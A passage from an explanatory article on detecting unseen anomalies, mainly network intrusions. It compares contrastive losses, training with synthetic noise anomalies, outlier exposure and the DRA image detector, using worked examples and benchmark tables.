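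The researchers also trained the detector on artificial defects, which they made by cutting the defective areas out of the ten known examples, altering them (by rotating or blurring, for example) and pasting them onto normal products. Like SMOTE's interpolated points, these derive from known anomalies, so they are unlikely to explain success on very different defects.

### Measuring only from benign flows

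Wilkie and colleagues limit the influence of known attacks with a loss called CLAD (Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection). It compares pairs of flows, and every pair includes at least one benign flow.

A network turns each flow into a vector of length 1. The distance between two vectors is d = (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 at right angles and 1 for opposite directions. For each benign flow in a batch, the loss is

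average of d² over the other benign flows + average of (1 − d)² over the attacks.

In a small example, two benign flows are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two attacks are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The benign flows are 0.1 apart, which adds 0.01 to the loss. The attack at right angles to the first benign flow adds 0.25 and the opposite one adds 0, for an average of 0.125. The total loss is 0.135, and training would reduce it mostly by turning the first attack further away from the benign flows. After training, the anomaly score depends on the angle between a new flow and the average direction of benign traffic.

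An ordinary supervised contrastive loss also takes each attack as a starting point and pulls it towards others of its class. CLAD omits this step, and Wilkie and colleagues argue that it therefore models only benign traffic, using attacks as a contrast. But the loss still bunches known attacks together in the direction exactly opposite the benign centre, because there is only one such direction.

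CLAD nevertheless did very well on the two attacks that Wilkie and colleagues kept out of training.

| Attacks in the test | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 known kinds | 0.9999 | 0.02% |
| Heartbleed (unseen) | 0.996 | 0.7% |
| SQL injection (unseen) | 0.998 | 0.3% |

Of the 11 detectors in the comparison, CLAD was the only one with an AUROC above 0.9 on both unseen attacks. A variant of the autoencoder beat CLAD on Heartbleed, with a false positive rate of 0.08%, but its rate on SQL injection was 34%.

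Each unseen kind still has only about a dozen flows. Even at these rates, catching 95% of Heartbleed flows would produce about 7,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows.

In a separate experiment, Wilkie and colleagues withheld two other attack types and measured the cosine distance of flows from the benign centre (1 minus the cosine similarity, so at most 2). The average distance was 0.004 for benign flows, 0.043 for withheld attacks and 1.92 for known attacks, equivalent to angles of roughly 5, 17 and 157 degrees. The withheld attacks were much closer to benign traffic than to known attacks, and the detector could find them only because most benign flows were even closer to the centre.

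The experiment also showed why the score has to match the loss. An ordinary contrastive loss produced representations from which a classifier given labels for the withheld attacks could pick them out. But many attacks lay closer to the benign centre than benign flows did, so distance from the centre was a poor score. With CLAD's representations, distance from the centre had an average AUROC of 0.9996 in validation, whereas distance to the nearest neighbour had 0.645.

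### Adding noise to the known attacks

A different remedy keeps the ordinary classifier but changes its training data, so that its likelihood ratio no longer favours "normal" where both normal data and known attacks are rare. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, by Lau, Zhou and colleagues, adds synthetic anomalies: random points drawn evenly from the whole range of the features and labelled anomalous. If known attacks have density p_K, the density of the combined anomaly class is

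p_A(x) = w·p_K(x) + (1 − w)·u,

where u is the constant density of the noise and w is the share of known attacks. This density can never fall below (1 − w)·u, so the ratio p_N(x)/p_A(x) can no longer explode. With w = 0 there are only synthetic anomalies, and the classifier becomes the normal-only detector of Steinwart and colleagues. With w = 1 it is an ordinary supervised detector.

In the earlier example, a single measurement follows N(0,1) in normal traffic and N(4,1) in known attacks. Half the anomaly class is now noise spread evenly from −10 to 10, with density 0.05. At x = −6, the normal density is about 6 in a billion. The known attacks add almost nothing to the anomaly density there, but the noise adds 0.025, so the ratio of normal to anomaly density is about 2 in 10 million.

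| x | Normal density ÷ density of known attacks | Normal density ÷ density of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 80 trillion | 0.0000002 |
| −3 | 485 million | 0.18 |
| 0 | 2,981 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

The ratio has hardly changed at x = 2, where the known attacks still determine the boundary, but the noise determines it on the left, where there are no known attacks. The next table includes new attacks drawn from N(−6,1), with every threshold set to give 1% false positives.

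| Ideal detector | Raises an alarm when | Known attacks detected | New attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, known attacks only | x > 2.33 | 95% | practically 0% |
| Normal-only | x < −2.58 or x > 2.58 | 92% | 99.97% |
| Classifier, known attacks and noise | x < −2.86 or x > 2.41 | 94% | 99.9% |

The mixture's detection rate on known attacks is about one percentage point lower, but it detects nearly all the new ones. It needs little noise to do this. If noise made up only a thousandth of the anomaly class, the ratio at −6 would still be about 1 in 8,000.

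The noise must cover the range in which attacks may appear. At x = −12, which is outside the noise's range, the ratio is as extreme as before. To handle this, Lau, Zhou and colleagues rescale every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and treat any later value outside that range as anomalous.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lau, Zhou and colleagues also prove that a neural network can learn the ideal boundary for this mixture, given enough data. Part of their argument is that noise makes the boundary easier to learn. Suppose normal data and known attacks occupy neighbouring regions that touch but do not overlap. Without noise, the chance that an example is normal jumps from 0 to 1 at the border, and a continuous function cannot closely approximate a jump. If there is noise on both sides and the density of normal data falls smoothly to zero at the border, that chance changes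 smoothly.

The theorem concerns excess error, the amount by which the trained classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. Let n_min be the smallest of three counts: normal examples, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies. With d features, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

( (log n_min)⁴ / n_min ) ^ ( α(q + 1) / (d + α(q + 2)) ).

Apart from the logarithm, no method can guarantee a faster rate under the same assumptions, which are:

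- The chance that an example is normal varies smoothly with its features. A larger α means a smoother function.
- Few examples fall where the two classes are almost equally likely. A larger q means fewer of them.
- Each group of examples is an independent sample from its own distribution.
- Training finds the network with the lowest loss among ReLU networks whose permitted size grows with the data.

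Because the rate depends on the smallest count, an operator with five labelled attacks cannot improve the guarantee by generating a million synthetic ones. The number of features matters even more. If α and q are both 1, halving the bound takes about 4 times as much data with one feature, ignoring the logarithm. With 119 features, it takes 2⁶¹ times as much, or about 2 billion billion. Learning may be much easier in practice because real data often vary in far fewer ways than they have features, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

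The theorem's guarantee also applies only to error on the mixture used in training. A detector that approaches the ideal boundary for known attacks and noise will catch a new attack only if the attack falls on the anomalous side of that boundary. The guarantee does not cover an attack that looks like benign traffic.

The experiments also did not use the networks in the theorem. For the 119 features of NSL-KDD, the theory requires a network that is too wide to train and at least 18 layers deep. Lau, Zhou and colleagues used a shallow network instead, because networks with 8 or 17 hidden layers did no better than chance.

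### Five benchmarks

Lau, Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers with and without synthetic anomalies on five datasets. They usually added as many synthetic points as real training examples. For most datasets, the training data contained normal examples and one kind of anomaly, and the test data also contained other kinds. All results are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over three runs.

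On NSL-KDD, they also varied the amount of noise, measured here relative to the real training data.

| Attack | Chance | No noise | 0.001 times | Equal amount | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.744 | 0.793 | 0.801 | 0.763 |
| Probing | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.503 |
| Remote access | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.598 | 0.609 | 0.633 | 0.553 |
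| Privilege escalation (listed as known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.431 | 0.298 |

Without noise, the classifier was worse than chance on denial of service and probing, as expected from the likelihood ratio for attacks on the far side of normal traffic from the known attack. Adding a little noise corrected most of this problem, but it also made the classifier worse at detecting the known attack, and detection declined further as the noise increased.

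It is not certain which attack was known. The experiment's description names remote access, but the results tables list privilege escalation. The tables are more likely to be right, because the researchers say they chose the kind of attack with the fewest training examples, and privilege escalation is by far the rarest kind in the test data. If the known attack was remote access, noise slightly improved its detection, and the drop was in detecting an unseen attack.

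The other four datasets were:

- **Thyroid**, with 21 medical features. The score for an unseen condition rose from 0.565 to 0.817. Without noise, the results also varied wildly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.465, which fell to 0.039.
- **Arrhythmia**, with 279 features and only about 300 training examples. The score for unseen heart conditions slipped from 0.854 to 0.846.
- **MVTecAD**, with 14 products, each photograph converted to 1,024 numbers by DINOv2. Many scores were already close to 1. For cables, the score rose from 0.795 to 0.868.
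- **AdvBench**, a collection of harmful and harmless texts, converted to 384 numbers each. Detectors generally struggled on it, even with three times the usual share of synthetic points.

In total, noise improved the classifier on 19 of 24 unseen categories. The paper also reports gains on 5 of 7 known categories, but those five include privilege escalation, where the score fell from 0.609 to 0.486.

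Noise helped less when the detector already had a model of normal data, improving Deep SAD on only 9 of the 24 unseen categories. On NSL-KDD, neither Deep SAD without noise nor the classifier with noise was better for every attack. Deep SAD scored 0.899 on denial of service and 0.871 on probing, well above the classifier, but only 0.058 on privilege escalation, where the classifier scored 0.486.

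Lau, Zhou and colleagues also tried training a normal-only detector and a classifier separately and multiplying their scores. None of the nine combinations they tested did better than chance on NSL-KDD or AdvBench. They suspect that the scores of separately trained models are not comparable enough to combine. They had also trained the normal-only detector to recognise everything in the training data, including known attacks, so it grouped those attacks with normal traffic.

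### Noise thins out in many dimensions

As with Steinwart and colleagues' method, almost no random points land near normal data when there are many features.

Suppose a flow has 82 features that each run from 0 to 1, and normal traffic varies around the middle of each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical normal flow lies about 0.9 from the centre of the space, while a typical noise point lies about 2.6 away and hardly any are closer than 2. An attack that shifts one feature by four standard deviations lies about 1.0 from the centre. A classifier with a spherical boundary of radius 1.5 would separate normal traffic from noise almost perfectly but still classify this attack as normal.

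Lau, Zhou and colleagues saw the same kind of gap in practice. Validation scores on normal data, known anomalies and synthetic anomalies were always high and usually perfect, but scores on unseen anomalies could be low. High scores on synthetic anomalies are therefore poor evidence that a detector will recognise real attacks. They also acknowledge that data with more features needs more synthetic points and a larger network.

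Yet coverage cannot fully explain why noise works. On NSL-KDD, the smallest amount of noise, about 70 points in a 119-dimensional space, raised the score for denial of service from 0.345 to 0.744. So few points cover almost none of that space. They probably worked by changing how the network extrapolates, so that it no longer classified everything on the far side of normal traffic as normal. MVTecAD, which had the most features and very few examples, also had the largest number of improvements. Lau, Zhou and colleagues suggest that its few labelled defects gave such a weak signal that any additional anomalies helped.

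Artificial anomalies can also be placed where they are most informative instead of being drawn at random. DROCC, another detector in the comparison, does this by searching for points that are difficult for the current network. On NSL-KDD it scored 0.930 on denial of service without any uniform noise, but only 0.577 on probing and 0.201 on privilege escalation.

### Outside images and altered images

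For photographs, uniform noise is a particularly weak stand-in for anomalies, because a network can learn to reject random pixels without learning anything about defects. Outlier exposure uses real images instead. According to Yao, Li and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues used random natural images from large collections as anomalies in training, assuming that these images were unlikely to be normal for the task.

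This replaces the constant density u with the density of images in general. A detector for chest X-rays, for example, would learn what separates them from other images. That could also make simple foreign images less likely to receive high density, since properties that all images share would tend to cancel in the ratio. But if the outside images are too different, the detector can reject them by their colours or backgrounds and learn little about subtle lesions.

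Ding, Pang and Shen (2022), in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, combined several substitutes for unseen anomalies. Their detector, DRA, uses one network to extract features and four small networks, called heads, to interpret them:

- One head learns from the labelled anomalies.
- One learns from artificial anomalies. For most datasets, the researchers made these by cutting a rectangle from a normal image, changing its colours and pasting it elsewhere. For medical images, they used outlier exposure with pictures from another medical dataset.
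- One looks at the difference between an image's features and the average features of five normal images.
- One learns what normal images look like as a whole.

The anomaly score is the sum of the first three outputs minus the last. Keeping the heads separate is meant to stop the labelled anomalies from dominating, and it worked better than training a single classifier on all the classes together.

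Ding, Pang and Shen tested DRA by training on anomalies of one kind and testing on all the others. They compared it with KDAD, a detector trained only on normal data, and DevNet, which learns from labelled anomalies without substitutes for unseen ones. The table shows average AUROCs.

| Images | KDAD, no anomalies | DevNet, ten anomalies | DRA, one anomaly | DRA, ten anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
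| Carpet | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Metal nuts | 0.734 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.945 |
| Fabric (AITEX) | 0.580 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.733 |
| Solar cells (ELPV) | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.766 |
| Mars rover photographs (Mastcam) | 0.644 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.695 |
| Digestive tract (Hyper-Kvasir) | 0.403 | 0.822 | 0.700 | 0.844 |

With ten labelled anomalies, DRA beat KDAD, the normal-only detector, on all six datasets. DevNet, an earlier supervised detector, beat KDAD on four of the six with the same number of labels, although Ding, Pang and Shen conclude that earlier supervised detectors do worse than KDAD on most datasets. Labels for one kind of defect evidently often help with others, perhaps because a scratch and a dent both disturb the same smooth surface. But DevNet did worse than KDAD on the rover photographs, where the anomalies range from meteorites to drill holes.

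The artificial anomalies helped on most datasets, but adding the head that learns from them lowered the results for Hyper-Kvasir's unseen classes. Ding, Pang and Shen suspect that the outside medical images differed too much from the real anomalies.

The normal-only baseline in this comparison was also weak. On carpets, the normal-only version of BGAD later scored 0.998 in the same kind of test, while DRA scored 0.935 with ten labelled anomalies, so a better model of normal carpet helped more than the labels did. BGAD's margin still improved results on harder products such as screws, where the normal-only version left more room for improvement.

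Outlier exposure is harder to apply to network traffic because the obvious outside source, another organisation's traffic, is almost all benign. A detector trained to reject that traffic would learn to treat unfamiliar but harmless activity as an attack, adding to the false alarms that already limit detectors trained only on normal data.
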